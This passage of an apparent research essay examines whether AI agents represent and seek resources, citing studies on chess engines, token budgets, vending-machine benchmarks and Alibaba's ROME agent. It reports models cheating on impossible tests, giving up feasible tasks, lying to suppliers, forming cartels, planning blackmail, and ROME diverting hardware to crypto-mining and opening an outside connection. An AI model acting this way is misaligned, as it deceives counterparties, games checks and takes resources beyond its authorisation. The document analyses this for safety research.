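The closest experiment in chess so far is on Leela Chess Zero, an open engine trained much like AlphaZero. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) checked which move the network would have chosen if it had stopped at each layer. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which a middle layer had the winning move but the final output was a different move. The solution involved a sacrifice in 87.3% of these puzzles, and the network usually replaced it with a quiet, safe move. Yet in 97.0% of the puzzles, the network's value output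 was higher for the position after the winning move than after the move it chose.

Sandmann and colleagues then steered the network to give less weight to the opponent's threats, and it solved 71.7% of the puzzles. Steering in random directions helped much less. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the network solved 519 more with the same steering setting but failed 129 that it had previously solved.

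This is causal evidence about caution. Some of that caution may concern material, because the threat score Sandmann and colleagues took from Stockfish includes attacks on undefended pieces. They did not test whether the network overvalues pieces as such. But their result limits what we can infer from the value output, since a network can rate a sacrifice highly and still not play it. The full engine is less affected, because with enough search it finds the winning moves.

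### Keys without chests

AlphaZero gives up pieces when that helps it win. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent that was much worse at judging when it no longer needed something. The agent moves through a maze containing keys and chests. Opening a chest uses up one key and earns a reward, while picking up a key earns no reward. In training, there were twice as many chests as keys, so nearly every key could be used to open a chest.

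Langosco and colleagues then put the agent in mazes with twice as many keys as chests. It routinely went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them could never open anything. These detours delayed the remaining reward. Sometimes the agent spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which showed how many it was carrying.

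*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) explains why training didn't correct this. In a maze with 3 keys and 10 chests, an agent that pursues keys for their own sake behaves almost like one whose only goal is to open chests, because both collect every key and then open chests. With 10 keys and 3 chests, the key-seeking agent makes long detours for seven useless keys. Training in mazes where keys are scarcer than chests therefore does little to favor one goal over the other. Langosco and colleagues add that keys may be the easier goal to learn, because the agent comes across them more often than it earns a reward.

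Shields played a similar role in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), where an agent gathers apples among monsters and a shield destroys any monster that runs into it. An agent trained on 25-step episodes kept collecting shields in 200-step episodes, and ended up with more shields and fewer apples than an agent trained on the longer episodes. Training on 100-step episodes was enough to fix the problem, because the agent then experienced periods with no monsters left.

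The agent may have come to value keys as an end in themselves, or it may still value them as a means but overvalue them because they were scarce throughout its training. Its behaviour fits both explanations. Removing every chest from the maze could help to distinguish them. An agent that wanted keys only for opening chests should lose interest in them, unless it had also failed to learn that a key is useless without a chest. Langosco and colleagues accept that other goals might explain what their agents did, and they did not look for an encoding of keys inside the network.

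They did examine the value output of their CoinRun agent, which ran to the end of the level instead of to the coin. The value was highest just before the end wall, and the coin made no discernible difference to it. But when the researchers made the wall passable, the agent ran through it, away from the highest-value positions, in all 114 cases where it reached the wall. So even if someone found that the key agent's value output rose with every key, that wouldn't establish what the agent was pursuing.

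AlphaZero does well on one of the three tests of representation, encoding an amount, but researchers have yet to show that this encoding drives its play. The key agent's behaviour clearly depends on keys, but nobody has checked whether it encodes the amount. It also fails part of the remaining test, because keys don't matter less to it when it already has more than it can use, as a resource should.

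### Is one goal enough?

The other part of that test is usefulness for more than one task. A rook can attack a king, defend a pawn or control an open line, and the best use changes from move to move. But AlphaZero does all these things to win, and we can't show that a network with only one final goal represents pieces as useful for many final goals.

Tomašev and colleagues come closest to varying the goal. They retrained AlphaZero from scratch under nine altered sets of rules. In one, a player who leaves the opponent with no legal move wins instead of drawing. This changes the goal but not how the pieces move, and the pieces' values stayed similar. The values changed more when the pawns could move differently. Material therefore seems useful for at least two slightly different goals, and its value depends heavily on what the pieces can do. However, each set of rules had its own network, so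 this is evidence about chess and not about how any one network represents pieces. The two goals are also similar, and the result doesn't extend to losing chess, where players try to get rid of all their pieces and an extra queen is usually a burden.

A coherence argument only needs a resource to be useful for one goal, so chess pieces can qualify. If AlphaZero gave up a rook and got nothing for it, we could call that a waste, because the rook would have helped it win. Stockfish's score for special combinations of pieces contributed almost nothing to predicting AlphaZero's value output, which suggests that the values of individual pieces roughly add up, as a measure of resources should. Instrumental convergence requires resources that are useful for many goals, and the value AlphaZero places on rooks is not evidence of what it would pursue outside chess.

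A better test would use a game in which the same materials serve several purposes. *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* (2026) studies an agent in Crafter, a survival game where the agent collects wood and stone, makes tools and eventually mines a diamond. Making a stone pickaxe, which lets the agent collect iron, requires wood, stone and a nearby table. The agent must also find food and water to stay alive. Researchers could check whether the value of wood falls once the agent has made everything that requires it. To test for many final goals, they would need to train one network to follow different instructions, such as mining the diamond or surviving as long as possible, and check whether it encodes wood the same way for each.

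## Tokens: what language models represent about their own budget

Tokens are a resource that language models use for every task, whereas AlphaZero uses its pieces only to win at chess. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and writes its answers, reasoning and commands to other software one token at a time. Its context window limits how much text it can take in at once, and users often set a lower limit because they pay for every token.

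A token budget runs down with use, like fuel, because tokens used to check a proof aren't available for the next question. Unlike fuel, leftover tokens are usually worth nothing once the task ends. The budget belongs to the operator, who can raise or lower the limit at any time.

### Supply, need and opportunity cost

A model's supply is the number of tokens it has left. Its need is the number the current task still requires. The opportunity cost of spending those tokens is what the model could have achieved with them on other tasks.

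Suppose a model taking an exam has 3,000 tokens left. Its current problem needs another 2,000, and two other problems need 1,500 each. Each problem is worth one mark. Finishing the current problem would leave too few tokens for either of the others, so the model would gain one mark by finishing it and two by abandoning it. If the model considered only whether it had enough tokens to finish the current problem, it would make the wrong choice.

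It is easy to measure one of these quantities and mistake it for another. If a model finishes an answer before reaching its limit, we can learn something from the answer's length about how many tokens the model needed, but not about how many were available. If the limit cuts the answer off, we know how many tokens were available but not how many more the model needed.

### Predicting the length of an answer

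In *How Much is Left?*, Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026) looked inside three small open models, including Llama-3.1-8B, for an estimate of how many tokens the model needs to finish its answer. The models counted up or down to a number and answered questions from five natural-language datasets, such as maths problems and trivia. If an answer is $T$ tokens long, the number remaining after token $t$ is $r_t = T - t$. The researchers used a linear probe to predict $T$ from the model's activations at the end of the question, before it had started to answer.

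The baseline always guessed the dataset's median length. On the natural-language datasets, the probe's average error was between 0.57 and 0.88 times the baseline's. For Llama on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the probe's average error was 42 tokens and the baseline's was 59.

No probe of this kind could be perfect, because a model's words are sampled partly at random and its answers to the same question vary in length. When Merzouk and colleagues sampled ten fresh answers to each GSM8K question, this variation alone accounted for an error of about 35 tokens. The probe therefore closed more than two-thirds of the gap between the baseline and the best possible prediction. But a simple formula based on the question's length and wording achieved about half of that improvement, so some of the probe's accuracy may come from the tendency of long questions to get long answers.

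A second probe read the activations after every token of the answer. It predicted the remaining length more accurately than the median did in all 20 combinations of model and dataset. In 13 of them it also beat a countdown from the first probe's estimate by more than a token, so the activations contain new information about length as the answer proceeds. In another model, Qwen3-4B, the predicted remaining length rose by about 73 tokens on average when the model wrote "Wait", as models often do before correcting a mistake. At comparable positions elsewhere, it fell by 0.7 tokens. This comparison can't show whether the probe was reading an estimate of the remaining work or just responding to the word "Wait", because we would expect the same pattern from either.

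Merzouk and colleagues also steered Llama along the probe's direction. The average GSM8K answer ranged from 155 to 283 tokens, compared with 227 without steering. They picked the layer after trying three and didn't test whether random directions would also change the length. They point out that steering shows the direction can control length but doesn't show that the model normally uses it.

These experiments don't test whether models represent their supply of tokens. The models were not told of any budget, and the analysis left out every answer that reached the limit of 1,024 tokens. That excluded more than 30% of Llama's answers on a dataset of long reasoning problems. Answer length is also a rough measure of need, because a wordy model writes more than the task requires.

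### Counting down to a limit

Deciding where to break a line is a small budget problem. Suppose a document has lines of up to 50 characters, the current line already has 42, and the next word needs ten, including its space and full stop. The word won't fit, so the writer has to start a new line. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, reliably breaks lines in the right place, although it receives text as a sequence of numbers and can't see the page.

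*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) describes how a language model judges whether the next word will fit on the current line. The model counts the characters since the last line break and infers the limit from the width of earlier lines. Several attention heads, the parts of a network that bring in information from earlier in the text, compare the two numbers. Each head responds most strongly at a different distance from the limit, and together they give a fairly precise estimate of the characters remaining. The model combines this estimate with the length of the word it is about to write. Because it encodes the two quantities along nearly perpendicular directions, a simple boundary separates the words that fit from those that don't.

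The model therefore encodes both a supply and a need, and compares them. This encoding also affects what the model writes. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced the activations for a count of 42 characters with those for other counts, they changed whether the model broke the line. Erasing the information about how many characters remained made the model's predictions worse mainly where the next token was a line break.

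In *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026) found a similar mechanism in a larger model, Llama-3.1-70B. They asked it for sentences with a set length and final word, such as ten words ending in "telescope". When they copied in activations from a request for a shorter sentence, the model became much more likely to write the final word at the shorter length. Three attention heads seem to do the counting, since their combined output rises steadily until just before the sentence ends.

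Even without an explicit target length, the model predicts that a random string will end at the same point as two earlier strings of equal length. Dunefsky and colleagues replaced the activations at the ends of the first two strings with activations from shorter ones, and the model then predicted that the third would end at roughly the shorter length. They also built probes from the heads' output and ran them on ordinary text, where the probes responded near the ends of tweets, DNA sequences and table cells, and during haikus.

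The same counting mechanism thus serves many tasks, but what it counts isn't much like a stock of fuel. A model gains nothing from a wider line, and if the user wants twelve words, a thirteenth is a mistake. Leaving space unused on a line loses nothing either, because the next line provides another 50 characters. The heads measure the distance to a mark, and the most distant marks in these studies, such as a tweet's 280-character limit, were only a few hundred characters away. The heads might track a budget of 100,000 tokens, but neither study tested this.

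### A reaction to running low

Larger budgets do have some effect inside a model. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions. They averaged the model's activations over the stories for each emotion and subtracted the average for all emotions, which gave a direction for each one, such as "desperate" or "calm". These directions concern how the model processes emotional situations, and don't imply that it feels anything.

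In one long coding session, the model had used much of its token budget and hadn't finished the work. It wrote in its reasoning, "We're at 501k tokens, so I need to be efficient". At this point the "desperate" direction became more active and the "happy" direction became less active.

Sofroniew and colleagues then tested how the "desperate" direction affected cheating, using seven programming tasks with tests that no honest solution could pass. One task was to add up a list of numbers within about a fifth of the time that Python's standard method needed for the longest list. The model could admit that this was impossible, or it could exploit a pattern in the tests. The test lists contained evenly spaced numbers, which a formula can add up almost instantly, so a program using that formula would pass the tests but give wrong answers for other lists.

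Across the seven tasks, the model cheated about 5% of the time when the researchers steered it strongly away from "desperate" and about 70% when they steered it strongly towards "desperate". Steering with "calm" had the opposite effect, reducing cheating from about 65% to about 10%. On the list task, steering towards "desperate" at half that strength made the model cheat every time, often without any sign of desperation in its text.

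This is strong evidence that the direction affects behaviour, but the direction doesn't store a token count. It also became active when a user described receiving an eviction notice, when programs kept failing their tests, and when the model planned blackmail to avoid restrictions due to begin within minutes. High activity therefore doesn't show that tokens are short, let alone how many are left. Sofroniew and colleagues also found that these directions track whatever emotion is relevant to the current text and don't keep a lasting record. The direction seems to represent bad situations in general, including running out of tokens.

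The budget example comes from a single session, and the programming tasks involved no token budget, so we don't know whether a low budget makes the model cheat. Researchers could test this by giving a model the same impossible task with different stated budgets and measuring how strongly the "desperate" direction activates and how often the model cheats. If lower budgets do lead to more cheating, users who set tight limits to save money may get dishonest work more often.

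### Misjudging what a task needs

A model can also act as though tokens are scarce when it has plenty. *Lost in Context* (Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues, 2026) tested six models from 2025 on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between pegs. With $n$ disks the shortest solution takes $2^n - 1$ moves, so 12 disks take 4,095. All the puzzles fitted within the models' limits, but the models sometimes gave up and wrote that the solution would be too long. Giving up in this way accounted for 73% of Claude Sonnet 3.7's failures and 66% of DeepSeek R1's, but only 5% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's.

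After each attempt, Igbinedion and colleagues asked the model how many tokens the solution had required. It overestimated by about 24% in attempts where it had expressed concern about its limits, and underestimated by 19% in the others. Attempts with such concerns were 15 percentage points less accurate, after allowing for the model and the number of disks, and their correct answers were 54% longer. The researchers conclude that overestimating the need leads models to give up. That is plausible, but they asked for the estimate afterwards, so models may have given higher estimates because they had already described the task as too long.

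In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked models for estimates partway through tasks. They recorded five models working in four environments: a box-pushing puzzle, a search task, software repair and a simulated warehouse. They then replayed each recording to the same model one turn at a time, told it how much it had used so far, and asked it either to give a range for how much more it would use or to say that success was impossible. A prediction of 300 to 600 tokens counted as an underestimate if the run went on to use another 800.

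In all 20 combinations of model and environment, underestimates outnumbered overestimates. The costs in the warehouse environment were money, time and storage space, so only 15 of the combinations involved a model's own computation. Models were also slow to predict failure. In runs that eventually failed, they still predicted success more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget.

The two studies are more consistent than they first appear. In both, models that keep working tend to underestimate how many tokens they need. The overestimates come from attempts that showed concern about the model's limits. A fixed tendency to underestimate or overestimate token needs wouldn't produce this pattern.

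Being good at a task did not make a model good at estimating its cost. These are the results for software repair, where the last column covers only successful runs:

| Model | Tasks completed | Ranges that contained the true remaining cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 71.9% | 30.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 68.8% | 22.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68.8% | 23.2% |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 57.8% | 44.3% |
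| Qwen3-235B | 33.3% | 6.5% |

Lin and colleagues report a weak correlation, about 0.35, between task success and estimation skill. The warehouse had no success rate, so the figure can include at most 15 pairs, and with so few pairs a correlation that size could easily arise by chance.

The estimates were still good enough to be useful. Stopping a run as soon as the model predicted failure would have saved 28 to 64% of the tokens in failed runs, and reduced the overall success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. Training raised a small Qwen model's accuracy at predicting whether box-pushing runs would succeed from 25.5% to about 90%. The model was less accurate at predicting token use, and even after further training its ranges contained the true number only 47% of the time. Trained models kept only 17 to 36% of their score on a different task, so most of what they had learned was specific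 to one kind of work.

### Dividing a budget between problems

A model working on one task can do well by comparing its budget with what the task needs. Opportunity cost matters when several tasks share a budget, as in *R³-Bench* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026). Each contest in this benchmark consists of six problems in mathematics, programming or abstract reasoning: three easy, two medium and one hard. The model sees all six at once and gets a point for each correct answer. Its budget is either 20% or 80% of what it would normally use on such a contest. In half of the tests, the budget is in tokens. In the other half, models can use tools, and the budget limits the number of actions they take, such as running a program.

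To find out what a better division could achieve, Wang and colleagues also ran every problem on its own at five budget levels, five times each. Let $q_i(\ell)$ be the share of runs in which the model solved problem $i$ at level $\ell$, and $b(\ell)$ the cost of that level. The best division of a total budget $B$ solves

$$\max_{\ell_1,\dots,\ell_6}\; \sum_{i=1}^{6} q_i(\ell_i) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{i=1}^{6} b(\ell_i) \le B$$

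where a problem can also get nothing. With six choices for each of six problems, there are only 46,656 divisions, so a computer can check them all.

A smaller case illustrates opportunity cost. Suppose a model has 1,000 tokens for two problems, each worth one point. It solves the first 60% of the time with 200 tokens and 80% of the time with 800. It never solves the second with 200, but solves it 60% of the time with 800. The best division gives 200 tokens to the first problem and 800 to the second, for 1.2 expected points. Moving 600 tokens from the second problem to the first would add 0.2 expected points but lose 0.6, reducing the total to 0.8.

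Wang and colleagues compared the best division with the actual results of six leading models from 2026. The best division scored higher in 71 of 72 comparisons and tied in the other, a test with tools. With token budgets, it averaged 1.16 more correct answers out of six.

The figure of 71 out of 72 is less damning than it sounds, because the best division is calculated from success rates that the model couldn't know when it started. It also benefits from luck in the single-problem runs. If a model's true chance of solving a problem is 50% at every level, there is about a 65% chance that at least one of the five levels will show four or five successes out of five. The calculation can then pick that level if the budget allows, so even a flawless planner would usually fall short of the best division.

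Other results from the benchmark don't depend on hindsight. The problems appeared in random order, so an early problem was no more valuable than a late one. With token budgets, every model was still less accurate on the sixth problem than on the first, at both budget sizes. Some decline is natural, since anyone who works through an exam in order may run out of time. But with the smaller budget, the first problem took between 20.5 and 52.9% of the text that could be matched to a problem, when an equal share would be 16.7%. It is hard to see why a model that took the other five problems into account would use half its budget on the first.

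In the tests with tools, the software displayed the remaining budget throughout, so the models didn't need to keep count. They still fell short, which suggests that knowing how much is left isn't the main difficulty. Wang and colleagues then made three of the models try every problem once before spending a second action on any of them. This rule raised all three models' programming scores, with DeepSeek-V4-Pro's rising from 2.60 to 4.10. It had mixed effects in mathematics and abstract reasoning, perhaps because a quick attempt reveals less there than a failed program does. The programming result is the best evidence that the models wasted some of their budget, since the rule used no information that they lacked.

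### Applying the three tests

The first test is whether a network encodes the amount of a resource. Language models encode their need for tokens, at least roughly, since probes can predict the length of their answers. They encode supply only in a limited sense, because researchers have found representations only of the characters left on a line and the words left in a sentence. None of these studies trained a probe to read how much of an overall token budget remains. Researchers could do this by giving a model the same task with different budgets and testing the probe on budgets excluded from its training. They would need to apply the probe thousands of tokens after the last mention of the budget, because otherwise it might only be detecting the number in the text. The evidence on opportunity cost is entirely behavioural.

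The second test, usefulness for more than one task, is harder to pass. The countdown heads in Llama work across many tasks, and Merzouk and colleagues' probes carry over to some extent, with those trained on natural-language data beating the baseline on other datasets in 29 of 44 cases. But a model can track tokens across many tasks without treating them as valuable. A model that treated tokens as a resource would save them when they were scarce and use them freely when they were plentiful. In the *R³-Bench* tests with tools, several models' failures suggested the opposite. They most often missed a problem because they had spent too much on others when the budget was small, and because they abandoned it after partial progress when the budget was larger. Part of this contrast is unavoidable, since overspending does more harm when the budget is small, but the second kind of failure shows that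 the models also held back when they had enough tokens to continue.

The line-break experiments clearly pass the third test, whether the encoding affects behaviour, because changing the encoded count changed what the model wrote. The evidence that a model uses its estimate of answer length is weaker. Steering towards "desperate" had a large effect on behaviour, but the representation it changed wasn't of an amount. Nobody in these studies has made a model's activations indicate that few tokens remain and then checked whether the model economises, which would be the equivalent of sending the delivery robot back to its charger. The positive results also come from different models, so no single model has passed all three tests for its token budget.

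### Reading preferences from spending

Tokens looked like a promising measure for coherence arguments, and *R³-Bench* partly uses them that way, because its goal is explicit. A model that uses tokens on one problem when they would have solved two others has wasted them by the standard of the contest, whatever the model prefers.

An agent with perfectly consistent preferences will still divide its budget badly if it thinks a problem will take 500 tokens when it takes 2,000. The underestimates in *BAGEN* are errors of this kind. They don't make a model's preferences incoherent, and money pump arguments don't rule them out.

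Observers who assume that a model spends its tokens efficiently could also misread its preferences. If it spent half its tokens on one problem, they might infer that it cared about that problem most. But if they shuffled the problems, the apparent preference would move to whichever one came first. The number of tokens a current model spends on a task is therefore a poor guide to how much it values the task.

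Models sometimes do worse with a larger budget. When Hy-3, a model from the Chinese company Tencent, was allowed four times as many actions, its average score fell from 1.80 to 1.56 in mathematics and from 1.22 to 0.80 in abstract reasoning. An ideal agent would have ignored any budget it couldn't use well, but real models may use the extra budget to abandon a correct answer or start work they don't finish.

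These weaknesses may not last. Lin and colleagues improved a model's estimates with fairly simple training, and companies have a clear financial reason to reduce waste. So Omohundro's prediction that advanced systems will use resources efficiently could still be right, even though today's models are poor evidence for it.

The prediction that models will also acquire resources needs separate evidence. In all these experiments, the researchers fixed the budget and the model could only spend it. A model could learn to divide 10,000 tokens perfectly without trying to get more. Testing whether agents try to acquire resources requires giving them a way to do so, such as money or access to hardware.

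## Money and compute in the hands of AI agents

Agents that run businesses can add to their own supply of resources, which the models in the token experiments could not do. They can earn money and spend it on whatever earns more, and some agents also control hardware that other people pay for. If Omohundro is right, we should expect capable agents to gather money and computing power even when their task doesn't call for it.

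### A vending machine and $500

The best-known test is *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), from the AI safety evaluation company Andon Labs. It gives a language model $500 and a simulated vending machine, and charges it a fee of $2 a day. The agent searches for wholesalers, orders by email, sets prices and collects the cash, while a second agent stands in for the worker who fills the machine. GPT-4o writes the suppliers' replies. It also gives each product a reference price, a usual level of sales and a price elasticity, which determines how far sales fall as the price rises. A run ends after 2,000 messages, or sooner if the agent can't pay the fee for ten days in a row.

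Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average of $2,218 over five runs, while a person who tried the task once, for five hours, finished with $844. But in its worst run Sonnet sold nothing. Most failures began with a small mistake about time. On the morning of a delivery date, the agent assumed that the order had already arrived, told the worker to stock the goods and got an error. It could have waited a few hours, but it usually did something else. In one run, Sonnet declared the business closed and reported the $2 fee it was still being charged to the FBI as a cybercrime. Claude 3.5 Haiku threatened a supplier with legal action at one second's notice over goods that had already been delivered.

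Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* simulates a full year and adds suppliers who overcharge or go out of business and customers who demand refunds. In a multi-agent version, the Arena, several models run competing machines at the same location. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports how models behaved as well as what they earned. The balances here are averages over five or six solo runs:

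| Model | Final balance | Reported conduct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers and kept goods it hadn't paid for |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Proposed or joined price cartels in all six of its Arena games |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, and refused most refunds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers and refused refunds, but rejected collusion about 30 times |

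These scores leave a lot of room for improvement. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000 in the year, roughly four times what GPT-6 Astra made.

### When the resource is also the score

The instructions in Vending-Bench 2 include the line "You will be judged solely on your bank account balance", so an agent that gathers money is doing what it was told. The instrumental convergence thesis is about agents that seek resources as a means to other goals. A high score therefore shows that a model can make money, but not that it would try to if it had been asked to do something else.

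Designers mostly describe these tests as measures of ability. Backlund and Petersson say that theirs measures the ability to acquire capital, which many scenarios of dangerous AI require. This ability matters because an agent that makes errors such as reporting its own fees to the FBI won't corner a market. But an agent's ability to acquire capital is separate from its inclination to do so, and later benchmarks have also mostly measured ability. *AutoVend* (2026) lists simulations of online stores, a supermarket and a cross-border shop, and notes that such tests judge agents mainly by their accumulated economic outcome. It adds that final outcomes alone reveal little about why an agent succeeded.

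The scoring rule also determines what counts as a resource, because it sets whether unsold goods are part of the goal or only a means to it. The original Vending-Bench scored net worth, which included unsold goods at their wholesale price. Vending-Bench 2 counts only money in the bank. Suppose an agent buys 100 cans at $1 each in the last week of a run and sells 30 of them at $2. It has spent $100, taken in $60 and still holds cans worth $70, so its net worth rises by $30 but its bank balance falls by $40.

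This makes stock more informative than money. An agent that values stock only for the sales it brings should stop ordering towards the end of the year and sell what it has. If it kept filling its storeroom in the last week, it would resemble the agent that collected keys after the chests had run out. Similarly, in its best run of the original test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ordered new products instead of using those already in storage. Backlund and Petersson attributed this to poor management. Unsold stock counted towards the score in that test, so the hoarding can't show that Sonnet valued stock for its own sake.

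Backlund and Petersson also removed the daily fee in five runs with GPT-4o mini, which reduced the agent's need for money and should have made it easier to build up cash. The model sold no more than before and seemed to get stuck waiting for the next day. A system that steadily pursued money, whether as a means or an end, would have kept selling. But GPT-4o mini was a weak model even at the time, and five runs are too few to show much when results vary this widely.

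Models may also know the money isn't real. Claude Fable 5.2 came only twelfth in November 2026. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news item, reports that it recognised the test and remembered from the paper that each product had an elasticity and a reference price. It took a supplier's closure for a trap and suspected that the businesses it dealt with were fake. It also placed orders too small to qualify for wholesale prices. We can't tell from its low balance how it would handle a real shop.

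### Lies, cartels and a dependent rival

The more useful evidence from these simulations is about unscored things, such as influence over suppliers and competitors. In Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Claude Fable 5 planned to sell stock wholesale to a competitor, "locking him into a dependent relationship where I control the supply chain". Controlling a supply chain doesn't itself add to the score. The model sought control as a way to make money, which is how Omohundro and Bostrom expect an agent to reason.

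Control of this kind is a resource in Tarsney's sense, because it changes which outcomes the agent can bring about. It is also rivalrous, because the competitor lost whatever control Fable 5 gained over its prices. The model's stated reason makes it fairly clear that control was a means to money. A firmer test would remove the link between control and money, for example by fixing the competitor's prices in advance. An agent that still tried to make the competitor dependent would seem to want control for some other reason.

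The results for price-fixing are similar. In 12 runs of other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in nine and Claude Opus 4.8 in four. With so few runs, a gap at least this large would appear about one time in ten even if the two models were equally inclined to collude. Fable 5 also wrote far more emails to other agents, which gave it more chances to collude, but Andon Labs also found that a larger share of its emails concerned coordination.

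In one of the more elaborate lies, Claude Opus 5.5 multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged those lower amounts. In another run, Opus invented a quote and the supplier matched it. Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the model's context window or its reasoning shows that it made the number up, so forgetfulness doesn't explain these cases.

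All the models had the same goal and similar opportunities, yet they behaved differently. GPT-6 Astra made the most money and never lied. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 took part in fewer cartels than earlier Claude models and earned less. Fable 5 finished behind both Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 in the Arena. This supports Thorstad's distinction between what would be useful to an agent and what the agent will pursue. Every model could lie to suppliers, and whether it did depended on how its developers had trained it.

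Even this evidence only concerns ways to make money, in a game where that was the goal. It shows that some models look for advantages the game doesn't score when these serve the goal they were given, but not that models with very different goals would look for the same ones. Models may also be less scrupulous when they believe nobody can be hurt. Fable 5, for example, reasoned that it could skip a payment because its customers were part of the simulation.

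### Shops with real customers

In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, selling real goods for real money. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers over Slack. It lost money. When someone offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, it replied that it would keep the request in mind. It sold tungsten cubes for less than it had paid, told customers to send payments to an account that didn't exist, and gave discount codes to almost anyone who asked.

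In the second phase, described in Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), the company used newer models and gave Claudius better tools, such as a record of what each item had cost. Weeks with losses became rare. One of the most effective changes was making the agent check prices and delivery times before it answered a customer. Adding a second agent, Seymour Cash, as chief executive helped less. Discounts fell by about 80%, but Cash approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them, and the number of refunds tripled. Anthropic suspects many of the problems came from training the models to be helpful.

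Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) covers seven vending machines run by AI agents in the offices of AI and technology companies. The machines' sales totaled more than $14,000, but none of the agents made a meaningful profit. One agreed to sell a customer $50,000 of store credit for $1,000, then let the customer pay the $1,000 out of the credit. Another customer had asked this agent to put a "trust" score and a "business" score in every message, and it seemed to prioritize those scores over profit. A later vending machine at *The Wall Street Journal* went bankrupt after reporters talked the agent into giving away its stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

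These agents had been told to make money but gave it away to please people. That would be strange for an agent with a strong tendency to gather resources. But an agent has to recognise a resource and protect it, and these models were bad at both, so their generosity may reflect poor judgement more than a lack of interest in money.

Andon Labs also looked for power-seeking, such as expanding into new markets, collecting sensitive information about customers or resisting shutdown. This treats resources more as options than as cash. It found that the agents sought influence only as far as the business needed. They tried to win more customers, but none refused maintenance or tried to bypass the agent above it, even after months of working together. The chief executive agent wrote about building an "empire" but did nothing to build one. The company also read notes that it had told the agents nobody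 else could see. This is fairly good evidence that the models of 2025 were not secretly trying to acquire resources in these settings, but we can infer little from it about models that can actually run a business.

A more recent test uses real money and much more capable models. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, models invent their own businesses and compete to make the most profit. According to *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026), Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses, with $1,000, a bank account and a debit card for each business. The models could create more agents, but they had no human help and could not approach customers uninvited.

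| Model | Sales | Average loss per business |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $256 |

All 15 businesses lost money, so an agent that kept its $1,000 unspent would have ranked first. The model that did rank first sold nothing. Since a new business usually has to spend before it earns, 77 hours is probably too short to show much about ability. The ranking also doesn't show whether a model spent little because it was careful or because it had run out of ideas. The test has the same limitation as the simulations, because profit was again the goal.

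### Hardware diverted to mining

The ROME incident is different because nobody had asked the agent for money. ROME is a language model from Alibaba, trained to carry out software tasks by writing and running code. Its developers' technical report, *Let It Flow* (2025), confirms that Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of suspicious traffic from the training servers, including attempts to reach internal systems and patterns typical of cryptocurrency mining. The team first suspected a faulty setting or an intruder. But the violations recurred across several training runs, at times when the agent was using tools and running code. The logs showed the agent starting the steps that led to the traffic.

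According to the report, the agent diverted graphics processors from training to mining, and in one case opened a remote-access connection to an outside machine. Neither action was requested or needed for its tasks. The developers object that the agent used hardware without authorisation, raised their costs and exposed them to legal risk. Their notion of a resource therefore depends on ownership, as do the lists of permitted changes in recent tests of side effects. The resource is also rivalrous, because a processor can't be used for training while it is being used for mining.

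The report calls the behaviour "instrumental side effects" of using tools under reinforcement learning, which is training by reward. The phrase combines two explanations. "Instrumental" implies that the agent mined because mining would help with something, while "side effect" implies that the mining helped with nothing and only accompanied behaviour that was useful.

An instrumental motive would explain the outside connection better than the mining. Money and outside access are useful for many goals, so an agent might seek them without being told to, even if its task didn't require them. But it would have to expect them to help with the task. The connection gave the agent options it didn't have before, whereas mining takes time to pay, a programming task is soon over, and it isn't clear how coins would help to fix a bug. The report's account of the incident doesn't quote any reasoning by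 the agent or say who would have received the coins.

The side-effect explanation depends on how training assigns credit. ROME's training builds on REINFORCE, a standard algorithm that makes the actions in successful episodes more likely. Suppose success earns a reward of 1 and failure 0, the agent succeeds in a share $b$ of all episodes, and it succeeds in a share $p$ of the episodes in which it mines. In the usual version, each action is pushed up by $1-b$ after a success and down by $b$ after a failure, so the average push on mining is

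$$p(1-b) - (1-p)\,b = p - b$$

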